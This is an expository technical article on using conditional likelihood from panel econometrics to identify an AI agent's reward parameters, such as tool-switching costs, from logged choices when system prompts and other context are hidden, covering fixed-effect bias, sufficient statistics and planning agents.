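# Inferring an AI agent's reward parameters from logged choices when the context is partly hidden: what conditional likelihood can identify

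## The question, the logs and the choice model

Conditional likelihood is a statistical method for learning from repeated choices when the choosers differ in unrecorded ways. Economists use it to study workers, firms and households. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through a series of actions and now mostly run on language models, leave similar records. An analyst may want to use these records to infer an agent's reward parameters, which are numbers in an assumed reward function that stay the same in every context, such as the penalty the agent attaches to switching tools. This is difficult because much of what influences an agent is not recorded. Operators write private instructions, users have traits that no field captures, and some agents retain memory between sessions.

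Suppose a customer-support agent chooses at each step between tool 1, which searches the help pages, and tool 0, which looks up the customer's account. It loses some reward whenever it switches from one tool to the other. Many companies deploy the agent, each with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. The analyst has a log from every deployment. Each log records the agent's successive choices and the observed circumstances of each, but omits the hidden context, including the system prompt.

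Suppose one log is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The agent may be staying with tool 1 because switching lowers its reward. Or switching may not affect its reward, and the prompt may include an instruction to try the help pages first. Economists call the first kind of persistence state dependence, because earlier choices change present payoffs. The second kind comes from differences between deployments that were present from the start.

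The two explanations can produce the same repeat rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is no switching cost, half of the prompts favour tool 1 and half favour tool 0, and the agent uses the favoured tool 88% of the time. Two consecutive choices under the same prompt then match in 79% of cases (0.88² + 0.12²). An agent unaffected by the prompt has the same repeat rate if its switching cost is the right size. Longer histories can distinguish the two agents. After 1, 1, 0, the agent with no switching cost returns to tool 1 with probability 79%, because two uses out of three suggest that the prompt favours that tool. The agent with a switching cost returns with probability 21%, because it repeats its last tool the other 79% of the time.

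The difference matters in practice because a temporary intervention can have lasting effects under true state dependence but not under stable hidden differences, as Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) point out in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*. If an operator disabled the help search for an hour and then restored it, state dependence would keep the agent on account look-ups for a while, whereas with only stable hidden differences it would return to its usual choices immediately. In the paper's application to household demand for cola, ignoring hidden differences between households understated the response of demand to a product's own price by up to about 85%.

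*Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) adds two more explanations, choice noise that is correlated over time and types that change. Both produce persistence that an analyst could mistake for a stable difference. An agent's type would change, for example, if its memory filled up during a deployment.

### The choice model

To separate the explanations, the analyst needs a model of how the agent chooses. Let $\alpha_i$ stand for the context effect of deployment $i$: the shift in the attractiveness of tool 1, relative to tool 0, that comes from unobserved features of the user, task or deployment. Let $c$ be the cost of a switch, the reward parameter of interest. If the agent does not look ahead, tool 1 has value $u_1 = \alpha_i$, less $c$ if the last tool was 0, and tool 0 has value $u_0 = 0$, less $c$ if the last tool was 1. The logit model makes the probability of each option proportional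 to the exponential of its value:

$$P(\text{tool 1}) = \frac{\exp(u_1/\sigma)}{\exp(u_1/\sigma)+\exp(u_0/\sigma)}$$

This rule is called a softmax in machine learning. The agent takes the better option nearly always when the noise scale $\sigma$ is close to zero, and about half the time when $\sigma$ is very large. Doubling $\alpha_i$, $c$ and $\sigma$ together leaves every probability unchanged, so choices can identify rewards only relative to the noise scale. The usual convention is $\sigma = 1$. A switching cost of 1 then multiplies the odds of changing tools by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

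Econometricians call $\alpha_i$ a fixed effect when they leave its distribution unrestricted. The name misleads people, and Arellano (2003), in *Discrete Choices with Panel Data*, notes that it has nothing to do with how the sample was drawn. Here it means that the analyst makes no assumption about how common or extreme the various prompts are, or how they relate to the circumstances in the log. A company whose customers mostly ask about bills may well write a prompt that favours account look-ups, and a method that assumed prompts were unrelated to circumstances would be wrong in that case.

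Many agents plan, and for them the present reward is only part of an option's value. Describing such an agent takes a few more terms. The state $s$ is whatever bears on present rewards and on what happens next; in the example it is just the last tool used. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$, including the context effect, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that state $s'$ follows. The Bellman equation for a planner with softmax choices, often called the soft Bellman equation, then reads

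$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

The left-hand equation defines the full value $Q$ of an action as the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the state to which it leads. That second part is the continuation value, the value the agent expects from all later steps if it takes the option now. The right-hand equation gives the value of being in a state as a smoothed maximum over the actions available there. With two tools and $\sigma = 1$ it exceeds the value of the better tool by at most $\log 2$, about 0.69. A soft-optimal policy puts these full values into the softmax:

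$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Planning changes behaviour even when rewards stay the same. Suppose the support agent has a context effect of 1 and a switching cost of 1 (again invented numbers), and has just used tool 0. If it does not look ahead, the two effects cancel and it switches to tool 1 half of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it switches 64% of the time, because it will probably choose tool 1 later too, and switching now avoids the switching cost then. The hidden prompt therefore affects the continuation value as well as the present reward.

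Two research fields arrived at this model separately. Economists working on dynamic discrete choice infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions, mainly to predict how behaviour would change under a new policy. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from demonstrations, usually to train another agent on it. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and trace the softmax and soft Bellman equation that the two share. The largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips.

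Economics and inverse reinforcement learning usually model the noise in an agent's choices differently. Economists assume that the agent always picks its best option, but that part of each option's payoff is a random shock only the agent sees. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning more often assume that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, when their scales match, the two models yield the same values, policy and distribution of logs, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of logged data. Both models assume that the agent optimises a reward function, but a learned policy, which is a choice rule produced by training, may not be optimal for any simple reward function.

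### Identification and estimation

A parameter is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. Here, unlimited data means an unlimited number of deployments, each with a history of the same short length. Estimation means calculating a value from a finite log, and an estimator can give a wrong value even when the data identify the parameter.

Suppose that moving to tool 1 costs $c_1$, moving back costs $c_0$, and the agent does not plan. Raising $c_1$ by one, lowering $c_0$ by one and raising every context effect by one leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. An analyst who doesn't know the prompts therefore cannot identify the two costs separately and can hope to learn only their sum. In *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018) work with the same sum in a model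 of firms, where it is the cost of entering a market plus the cost of leaving it. The support agent has the same cost $c$ in both directions, so $c$ is half of the sum. Planning adds another ambiguity, because different reward functions can produce the same soft-optimal policy.

The obvious way to estimate $c$ fails when histories are short. It gives every deployment its own $\alpha_i$ and fits them all together with $c$ by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the values that make the logged choices most probable. Statisticians call the context effects $\alpha_i$ incidental parameters because they are not of interest in themselves and their number grows with the sample. Each $\alpha_i$ is estimated from the few steps of one deployment, so more deployments add new context effects without improving the estimates of existing ones. As *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed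 Effects* (2022) explains, the errors in these estimates do not average out, but carry over into the estimate of the shared parameter.

Arellano derives the exact size of the damage for two-step histories. We can set the switching cost aside for now and suppose that at the second step of every log the customer has pasted in an error code, which raises the attractiveness of tool 1 by $\theta$. Tool 1 then has probability $\Lambda(\alpha_i)$ at the first step and $\Lambda(\alpha_i+\theta)$ at the second, where $\Lambda(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function.

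A deployment with the history 0, 0 or 1, 1 doesn't affect the estimate of $\theta$, because its estimated context effect goes to minus or plus infinity and fits the choices perfectly whatever the value of $\theta$. For the histories 0, 1 and 1, 0, the best-fitting context effect is $-\theta/2$. With that value substituted into the likelihood, the maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta$ is the number for which $\Lambda(\theta/2)$ equals the share of 0, 1 among these mixed histories. But the true share is $\Lambda(\theta)$ for every value of the context effect, so the estimate tends to $2\theta$ as the number of deployments grows. If $\theta$ is 1, about 73% of the mixed histories are 0, 1, and the estimate is 2. The pasted error code then seems to multiply the odds of a help search by 7.4 when it really multiplies them by 2.7.

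The exact doubling is specific to that design, and the error in the switching cost can be worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true cost is 1, the prompts have no effect, and each log records three steps after an initial use of tool 0. If each deployment has its own $\alpha_i$, direct calculation shows that the estimated cost tends to about −0.2, as though the agent liked switching. This happens because $\alpha_i$ can perfectly fit any history in which all three steps use the same tool, so the cost is estimated from the remaining histories, which contain a disproportionate number of switches. The same logs do identify the cost if the analyst conditions on a summary that makes $\alpha_i$ cancel.

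Longer histories reduce the bias. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With one context effect per deployment and $T$ steps in each, that is roughly $1/T$. For yes-or-no choices, Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, describes the standard finding as a substantial bias away from zero in small groups that diminishes as the groups grow. His simulations leave out models in which the last choice affects the next, so they don't directly cover switching costs. The estimated standard errors in his simulations are also too small, which would make an analyst too confident in a biased estimate.

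How much this matters for AI agents depends on how many calls share the same context effect. The brute-force estimate may be good enough if one prompt stays in force for ten thousand tool calls. But it breaks down if the hidden context changes with every user and a typical conversation has four calls.

### Earlier work on the choices of AI agents

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study that applies this form of conditional likelihood to an AI agent's logs. Such searches are harder because similar names refer to two different methods. *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (2026) recounts that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced a "conditional logit" in 1973 for choices among alternatives. The method that deals with hidden context is the one the epidemiologists Ross Prentice and Norman Breslow used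 in 1978. They conditioned on the number of cases in each matched group of patients, so that the group's own intercept cancelled.

The closest AI study uses McFadden's model. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five language models sets of interchangeable tools that differed in one field of their descriptions, and estimated how much each difference shifted the choice after adjusting for the order in which the tools appeared. Renaming an e-mail tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut its selection rate to between 1% and 10% in two-tool comparisons. The estimated coefficients resemble reward parameters, but the experimenters controlled the requests and tool descriptions, and every trial was a single choice with no previous step. An analyst of deployment logs lacks that control and has to account for choices that follow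 earlier steps.

In related work, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) examines AI agents' choices among consumer products and includes a separate effect for each trial, which absorbs whatever the options in that trial have in common. Its model is linear in the probabilities. Arellano shows that in a linear model, taking differences removes a constant effect from histories as short as two observations. Taking differences does not remove such an effect when it is inside a softmax.

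## How conditioning removes a constant context effect

Conditioning removes a constant context effect from a softmax model, much as taking differences removes one from a linear model. The analyst groups histories so that the context effect multiplies the probability of every history in a group by the same factor. That factor cancels when histories in the same group are compared, so any remaining differences in probability come from the reward parameters.

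### Two independent choices

Take again the two-step logs of the previous section, in which an error code at the second step raises the attractiveness of tool 1 by $\theta$ and the last choice has no influence. The agent uses tool 1 exactly once in the histories 0, 1 and 1, 0, which have the probabilities

$$P(0,1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_i}} \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha_i+\theta}}{1+e^{\alpha_i+\theta}}, \qquad P(1,0) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{1+e^{\alpha_i}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_i+\theta}}$$

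The denominators are the same. The numerators are $e^{\alpha_i+\theta}$ and $e^{\alpha_i}$, so the factor $e^{\alpha_i}$ cancels when we divide the first probability by the sum of the two:

$$P(0,1 \mid \text{one use of tool 1}) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i+\theta}}{e^{\alpha_i+\theta}+e^{\alpha_i}} = \frac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}} = \Lambda(\theta)$$

The timing of the single help search depends only on $\theta$. The cancellation of the context effect relies on the assumption that the choice noise is logistic, which needs to be examined separately.

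Suppose $\theta$ is 1. Under a prompt that discourages help searches, with a context effect of −2, the history 0, 1 has probability 23.7% and 1, 0 has probability 8.7%. Under a prompt that encourages them, with a context effect of +2, the probabilities are 11.4% and 4.2%. In both cases, 0, 1 accounts for 73.1% of the mixed histories. An analyst can therefore pool the mixed histories from all deployments and estimate $\theta$ as the logarithm of the number of 0, 1 logs divided by the number of 1, 0 logs. As deployments accumulate, this estimate approaches the true value of 1, whereas fitting a separate context effect to each deployment gave 2.

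The prompts still determine how many logs are useful. Mixed histories make up 32% of the logs when the context effect is −2 and 16% when it is +2. A prompt that almost forbids one of the tools produces very few mixed histories.

The calculation works for any observed attribute $x_t$ that adds $\theta x_t$ to the value of tool 1. The probability of the history 0, 1 among the mixed histories is then $\Lambda(\theta(x_2 - x_1))$, which depends only on the change in the attribute. An attribute that stays fixed within each log, such as the customer's language, cancels along with the context effect, so we cannot learn its influence on the agent from these logs.

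With more than two steps, the analyst conditions on the total number of times the agent used tool 1. If $y_t$ is 1 when the agent uses tool 1 at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid \text{total}) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta \sum_t x_t y_t\right)}{\sum_{d} \exp\left(\theta \sum_t x_t d_t\right)}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all sequences $d$ of zeros and ones with the same total. If the agent makes one help search in three steps, the error code is present only at the second step, and $\theta$ is 1, then the search falls on the second step with probability 58% and on each of the others with probability 21%. This formula has the form of McFadden's conditional logit, with whole histories in the role of the alternatives, so ordinary software for McFadden's model can fit it.

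Georg Rasch introduced the method in 1960 for intelligence tests. In his model, the hidden effect is a person's ability, and the shared parameters describe how hard the questions are. Among people with the same number of correct answers, the probability of each pattern of right and wrong answers depends only on the questions' difficulty. Erling Andersen showed in 1970 that the conditional estimator converges to the true value under mild conditions. Chamberlain adapted the method to economics in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* (1979), which economists usually cite by its 1980 journal publication.

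A later handbook chapter by Chamberlain describes two weaknesses. One is that the estimate gives the effect on odds but little information about probabilities. If $\theta$ is 1, the error code multiplies the odds of a help search by 2.7 under every prompt. But it raises the probability from 12% to 27% when the context effect is −2, and from 88% to 95% when it is +2. To predict how many more help searches the code will cause across all deployments, the analyst would need to know how common the various prompts are, which conditioning does not estimate.

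The argument also requires that the choices in a log be independent of one another, given the context effect and the observed attributes, and that earlier choices not affect later attributes. If a help search at the first step often leads the customer to paste in the error code, the formula above is wrong.

### Sufficient statistics

In this model, the number of times the agent used tool 1 is a sufficient statistic for the context effect. Given that number, the probability of the particular history does not depend on the context effect. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it contains no more detail than it needs to be sufficient.

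Conditioning on more than a minimal sufficient statistic can discard useful information. The number of uses together with the first choice is also a sufficient statistic, but it is not minimal. In two-step logs, conditioning on both would put 0, 1 and 1, 0 into separate groups, each with only one possible history, leaving no histories to compare.

As Aguirregabiria and colleagues observe, the whole history is always a sufficient statistic. But conditional on itself, a history has probability 1 whatever the context effect and reward parameter, so this probability gives no information about the reward parameter. The hard part is finding a sufficient statistic coarse enough that the probability of a history, conditional on the statistic, still depends on the reward parameter.

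For many models no such statistic exists. Dobronyi, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, add that conditioning can miss information even when a useful statistic exists, because the number of logs in each group may depend on the parameter. So the logs may still contain information about a parameter that conditional likelihood fails to identify.

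### When the last choice matters

Now suppose the agent does not plan and incurs a penalty $c$ each time it switches tools. The log odds of tool 1 (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of tool 0) are $\alpha_i - c$ after tool 0 and $\alpha_i + c$ after tool 1. If we write $a_i = \alpha_i - c$ and $\gamma = 2c$, these become $a_i$ and $a_i + \gamma$. The state-dependence parameter $\gamma$ is the total penalty for switching to tool 1 and back.

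The two-step argument fails here, because the last choice is an attribute that depends on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the agent has just used tool 0 and then makes two choices. Dividing the probability of 0, 1 by that of 1, 0 gives

$$\frac{P(0,1)}{P(1,0)} = \frac{1+e^{a_i+\gamma}}{1+e^{a_i}}$$

which still contains the context effect. If $\gamma$ is 1, the history 0, 1 makes up 55% of the mixed histories when $a_i$ is −2 and 72% when $a_i$ is +2. The trouble comes from the denominators of the softmax. At the second step the denominator is $1+e^{a_i}$ if the agent has just used tool 0 and $1+e^{a_i+\gamma}$ if it has just used tool 1, so the two histories no longer have matching denominators.

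One more step is enough to restore the match. Again let the earlier choice be 0, and compare history A, which continues 0, 1, 1, with history B, which continues 1, 0, 1:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{a_i}} \cdot \frac{e^{a_i}}{1+e^{a_i}} \cdot \frac{e^{a_i+\gamma}}{1+e^{a_i+\gamma}}$$

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{a_i}}{1+e^{a_i}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{a_i+\gamma}} \cdot \frac{e^{a_i}}{1+e^{a_i}}$$

In both histories the agent chooses twice just after using tool 0 and once just after using tool 1, so the denominators multiply to the same product. The numerators multiply to $e^{2a_i+\gamma}$ for A and $e^{2a_i}$ for B. Therefore

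$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \gamma$$

whatever the hidden prompt. The table shows the cancellation for $\gamma = 1$.

| $a_i$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | A as a share of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 73.1% |
| 0 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 73.1% |
| +2 | 10.0% | 3.7% | 73.1% |

Both histories contain one use of tool 0 and two uses of tool 1, and both end with tool 1. The two uses of tool 1 are consecutive in A but not in B. A hidden preference for tool 1 changes the probability of both histories by the same factor, while a switching cost favours A.

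Suppose the analyst finds 400 logs of A and 147 of B. The estimate of $\gamma$ is $\ln(400/147)$, or about 1.0, which means a penalty of about 0.5 per switch. Its standard error is $\sqrt{1/400+1/147}$, or about 0.1. The 547 logs can come from deployments with very different prompts, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the strength of any prompt.

Comparing A with B also avoids the error described in the previous section, where fitting a context effect to every deployment gave an estimate of about −0.2 for a true switching cost of 1. In that example, A makes up 14.4% of the logs and B 1.9%. The log of their ratio is 2, and half of that is 1, the true cost.

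Logs that start from tool 1 contain a second pair of histories, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, whose log ratio is also $\gamma$. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that the model can therefore be tested by checking whether the two pairs give the same answer. If the first pair gave 1.0 and the second 0.2, with enough logs to rule out chance, something in the model would be wrong. The context effect might change during a log, or the agent might respond to how long it has been using a tool as well as to which tool it used last. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the model is right, since two errors can offset each other.

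In *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects for panel and network data*, Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2025) trace this use of conditional likelihood to Chamberlain's 1978 work, which built on a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. Economists more often cite Chamberlain's 1985 account.

### The general form and the rank condition

For longer logs it helps to separate the part of the log-probability that involves the context from the part that does not. Let $y_0$ be the first recorded choice, followed by $T$ more steps. Let $n_1$ be the number of times the agent uses tool 1 in those steps, and $n_{11}$ the number of times it uses tool 1 immediately after using tool 1. Given the first choice, the log-probability of the rest of the history is

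$$-T\ln(1+e^{a_i}) + n_1(a_i - \ell_i) + (y_T - y_0)\,\ell_i + \gamma\, n_{11}, \qquad \ell_i = \ln\frac{1+e^{a_i+\gamma}}{1+e^{a_i}}$$

The first term is the same for all histories of a given length. Every other term that contains the context effect multiplies $n_1$, $y_T$ or $y_0$. If two histories have the same values of all three, the context affects their probabilities equally, and one can be more probable than the other only if their values of $n_{11}$ differ.

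The statistic has to include the first choice because the model doesn't explain it. The log may begin mid-session, and the agent's first recorded choice may depend on the prompt. Econometricians call this the initial conditions problem. In 2018 Aguirregabiria and colleagues held that the difference $y_T - y_0$ was enough, but their 2019 version conditions on both $y_0$ and $y_T$ because it doesn't restrict how the first choice relates to the hidden context.

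The general form of the method replaces these particular counts with vectors. If $h$ is a history, the model must allow us to write

$$\ln P(h) = U(h)'\,g(\alpha_i) + S(h)'\,\beta$$

apart from a constant. Here $U(h)$ is a list of summary statistics, $g(\alpha_i)$ is a list of terms that depend on the context, $S(h)$ is another list of statistics, and $\beta$ contains the shared parameters. In the two-tool example $U$ is $(y_0, y_T, n_1)$, $S$ is $n_{11}$, and $\beta$ is $\gamma$. The conditional likelihood of a history is then

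$$P(h \mid U) = \frac{\exp\{S(h)'\beta\}}{\sum_{h'} \exp\{S(h')'\beta\}}$$

where the sum runs over all histories $h'$ with the same value of $U$ as $h$. The factor $\exp\{U'g(\alpha_i)\}$ appears in every term and cancels. The analyst doesn't have to know the functions in $g$ or even be able to calculate them.

The formula shows which logs are informative. The log 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 from the previous section contributes nothing to the estimate of the switching cost. Its single use of tool 0 could fall in any of five places without changing the first choice, the last choice or the total. The agent uses tool 1 straight after tool 1 four times in each case, so the five histories are equally probable whatever the switching cost.

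A log such as 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 does contribute to estimating $\gamma$. Ten histories share its summary, and in four of them the two uses of tool 0 are adjacent. The probability that they are adjacent is 40% if there is no penalty for switching ($\gamma = 0$) and 64% if $\gamma = 1$. Conditioning therefore discards how often the agent used tool 1 overall, which may be due to the prompt, and keeps how its choices cluster.

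To identify $K$ shared parameters, the analyst needs $K$ independent comparisons, a requirement that Aguirregabiria and colleagues state as a rank condition. The condition uses $K+1$ histories $A_0, \dots, A_K$ that have the same $U$, and a matrix whose $K$ rows are $S(A_j) - S(A_0)$. If the matrix is invertible, the log ratios of the histories' probabilities give $K$ equations with exactly one solution. With one parameter, the condition requires two histories that have the same $U$ but different $S$, as A and B do.

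Their lemma states the condition as necessary and sufficient, but it is only sufficient. Comparisons from different groups can be combined because each gives a valid equation for the same parameters, and their examples with several options rely on this. The comparisons only need to determine every parameter when taken together.

The condition fails, for example, when two events always occur together. Suppose customers who paste in an error code always mark the request as urgent at the same time, and each event separately affects the agent's choice of tool. Every comparison then involves only the sum of the two effects, so collecting more logs like these can't separate them. A few customers who do one without the other would be enough to identify the two effects, though perhaps not to estimate them precisely.

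Other failures are harder to foresee. If the last two choices both affect the current one, conditioning removes the last choice's effect along with the context, so conditional likelihood can identify the effect of the choice before last but not that of the last one. Aguirregabiria and colleagues attribute this result to Chamberlain.

### Observed circumstances and the last choice together

Real logs contain changing circumstances as well as switching. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (Honoré and Kyriazidou, 2000) gives conditions under which an analyst can estimate the effects of both. It adds $\theta x_t$ to the log odds to represent circumstances, then compares histories with the same first and last choices, where the two middle choices are 0, 1 in one history and 1, 0 in the other.

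The context effect does not cancel in general. At the third step the agent has just used tool 1 in one history and tool 0 in the other, while at the second step the situation is reversed. The two denominators therefore trade places, and their product stays the same only if the attribute has the same value at both steps. When $x_2 = x_3$, the ratio of the probabilities is free of the context effect:

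$$\ln\frac{P(y_0,0,1,y_3)}{P(y_0,1,0,y_3)} = \theta\,(x_2 - x_1) + \gamma\,(y_3 - y_0)$$

If the attribute records whether an error code is present, the analyst keeps only the logs in which it does not change between the second and third steps. An attribute such as the length of the customer's message almost never has exactly the same value at both steps. For attributes like this, Honoré and Kyriazidou give each log a weight that falls as the gap between $x_2$ and $x_3$ grows, and they narrow the range of acceptable gaps as the number of logs increases.

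This makes the estimator converge more slowly. With one continuous attribute and the weights used in the simulations, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$, where $n$ is the number of logs, instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many logs instead of four, and further continuous attributes slow convergence further. In the simulations, the estimator still had a smaller median absolute error than maximum likelihood with a separate effect for every individual, at every strength of state dependence and every history length tested. But its bias grew sharply as state dependence became stronger.

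The matching requirement rules out some attributes. Honoré and Kyriazidou note that a separate effect for each period is impossible because no period repeats. The number of tokens in an agent's transcript would cause the same problem, since it rises at every step. If transcript length itself affects the choice of tool, steps two and three never match, and this form of conditioning leaves no valid comparisons.

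### More than two options

Most agents have more than two tools. Suppose the support agent can also search the web, which we call tool 2. Each deployment now has a context effect $\alpha_i(j)$ for every tool $j$, so a prompt may encourage web searches and discourage help searches. Let $c_{jk}$ be the penalty for switching from tool $j$ to tool $k$, with $c_{jj} = 0$.

The comparison that worked for two tools carries over. After an earlier use of tool 0, history A continues 0, $j$, $k$ and history B continues $j$, 0, $k$, where $j$ and $k$ are tools other than 0. Both histories use each tool the same number of times, and in both the agent chooses twice just after tool 0 and once just after tool $j$. The context effects and the denominators cancel as before. What remains are the switching costs, which are $c_{0j} + c_{jk}$ in A and $c_{0j} + c_{j0} + c_{0k}$ in B, so

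$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = c_{j0} + c_{0k} - c_{jk}$$

The right-hand side is the extra penalty for going from $j$ to $k$ through tool 0 instead of directly. With invented counts of 300 logs of 0, 1, 2 and 182 logs of 1, 0, 2, it is about 0.5. The agent therefore loses 0.5 more, relative to the noise scale, when it moves from the help search to the web search through an account look-up than when it moves there directly.

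This doesn't reveal the individual costs. All three could be 0.5, or the two stages of the detour could cost 1 each and the direct switch 1.5. Other comparisons wouldn't reveal them either because, as with two tools, we can raise the costs of switching into a tool and offset the change exactly by lowering the costs of switching out of it by the same amount and raising its context effects.

With $J+1$ tools there are $J(J+1)$ switching costs, and $J$ independent adjustments of this kind leave behaviour unchanged. We can therefore identify $J^2$ combinations of the costs from logs, the same number that Aguirregabiria and colleagues derive. With three tools, we can identify four combinations of the six costs. Any other tool could replace tool 0 as the point of comparison without changing this count.

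When $j$ and $k$ are the same tool, the formula gives the round-trip cost $c_{j0} + c_{0j}$, which was $2c$ in the two-tool example. If we also assume that every switch has the same cost $c$, the comparison gives $c$ when $j$ and $k$ differ and $2c$ when they are the same. If the second value estimated from the logs were not about twice the first, that would be evidence against a single switching cost.

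## What changes when the agent plans ahead

Conditioning worked for an agent that doesn't plan because the context effect added the same amount to the log odds of tool 1 at every step. For an agent that plans, the context effect also changes the continuation value, the part of an option's value that comes from later steps, and this change can differ from step to step.

Suppose the support agent has a switching cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (invented numbers, as in all the examples here). If the agent considered only its immediate reward, raising the context effect by 1 would always raise the log odds of a help search by 1. Planning adds a second term to the log odds for the current choice's effect on later switching costs. This term is 0 when the context effect is 0, 0.56 when it is 1, 0.78 when it is 2 and 0.86 when it is 3. An analyst who can't see the prompt can't calculate this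 term. The term also depends on the discount factor, which may differ between deployments.

Aguirregabiria (2022), in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, recalls that economists commonly believed fixed-effects methods could not cope with this problem. Aguirregabiria and colleagues showed that in some cases they can, in the working paper of 2018 that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 2021. Their sufficient statistic has to cancel the continuation values as well as the context effect, while leaving some variation that depends on the reward parameters. (Proposition numbers below follow their 2019 version.)

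These results rest on the fact that an option's continuation value depends only on the state it leads to. If an option leads to the same state from two different starting states, its continuation value is the same in both. A difference in the option's present reward between the two can then show up in the agent's choices without being confused with a difference in continuation value.

### When only the last choice matters

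Switching costs satisfy this condition. If the support agent chooses tool 1 now, it will start the next step with tool 1 as its last choice, whether it had just used tool 0 or tool 1. The next state therefore depends on the current choice but not on the current state, which Aguirregabiria and colleagues call the key feature of the model in their 2018 version.

Let $V_i(1)$ and $V_i(0)$ be the values, in deployment $i$, of starting a step with tool 1 or tool 0 as the last choice. The log odds of tool 1 are then

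$$a_i + w_i \ \text{ after tool 0}, \qquad a_i + w_i + \gamma \ \text{ after tool 1}, \qquad w_i = \delta\,\{V_i(1) - V_i(0)\}$$

where $a_i$ and the round-trip switching cost $\gamma$ have the same meaning as before. Planning therefore replaces one unknown number per deployment, $a_i$, with another, $a_i + w_i$. The analyst was going to cancel that number anyway, so the previous section's derivation goes through unchanged. The sufficient statistic is the same, and three steps after the first recorded choice are still enough to identify $\gamma$ (Proposition 2).

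We can check this with the agent whose context effect and switching cost are both 1. After an earlier use of tool 0, the history 0, 1, 1 has probability 22.0% if the agent doesn't plan and 21.5% if it plans with a discount factor of 0.9. The history 1, 0, 1 has probability 3.0% without planning and 2.9% with it. The ratio of the first history's probability to the second's is 7.4 in both cases, and its logarithm is 2, the true round-trip cost.

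The analyst doesn't need to know the discount factor, assume that it is the same in every deployment, or solve the Bellman equation, which often takes more computation than any other part of estimating a model of a planning agent. Aguirregabiria points out that the computation needed for conditioning does not grow with the number of possible states. It does grow with the length of the logs, because the denominator of the conditional likelihood sums over possible histories. With six options, there are about 8,000 histories of five steps and 60 million of ten. Aguirregabiria and colleagues suggest cutting long histories into shorter ones, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

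An analyst cannot tell from the logs whether the agent plans. As long as the switching cost stays at 1, a planner with a context effect of 1 behaves exactly like a non-planner with a context effect of 1.56. If an operator made switching free, the planner would have no reason to consider which tool it will be holding later. It would then use the help search 73% of the time, compared with 83% for the non-planner. So an analyst who estimates the switching cost correctly may still be unable to predict how the agent will behave when that cost changes.

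The result also requires the future to look the same from every step. Aguirregabiria and colleagues assume that the decision problem has no end date, and they acknowledge that ruling out time trends in this way may be unrealistic in some applications. A constant chance that the session ends at each step meets the requirement, since it works like a lower discount factor. A fixed step limit that the agent knows about violates it, because $w_i$ shrinks to zero as the limit approaches. In the example, the planner moves from tool 0 to tool 1 with probability 64% when the end is far off, 63% two steps before the last, 60% one step before it and 50% at the last step. The resulting error is small, as histories taken from the final three steps would give a round-trip cost of 2.01 instead of 2. It could be much larger if the agent received a big reward at the end that depended on the tool it was using.

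### When payoffs depend on how long the agent has kept to a choice

A coding agent, for example, may work from notes it has made on a set of files. At each step it either keeps using its old notes (1) or re-reads the files (0). Keeping the notes becomes less attractive as they get older. Economists call this duration dependence, meaning that earlier choices affect present payoffs through the time since the agent last changed its choice. They have long studied the same problem using a manager who decides each year whether to keep an ageing machine or replace it.

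Let the duration $d$ be the number of steps for which the agent has carried on since it last re-read the files. Re-reading sets $d$ to 0, and carrying on raises it by 1. The log odds of carrying on are

$$\alpha_i + b(d) + w_i(d+1), \qquad w_i(d) = \delta\,\{V_i(d) - V_i(0)\}$$

Here $b(d)$ is how much the payoff from carrying on changes when the notes are $d$ steps old instead of fresh, so $b(0)=0$. If switching between the two activities carries a penalty, $b(1)$ and all later values include the penalty for switching both ways, but the increments from $b(1)$ onwards do not. We assume that the immediate payoff from re-reading is the same however old the notes are.

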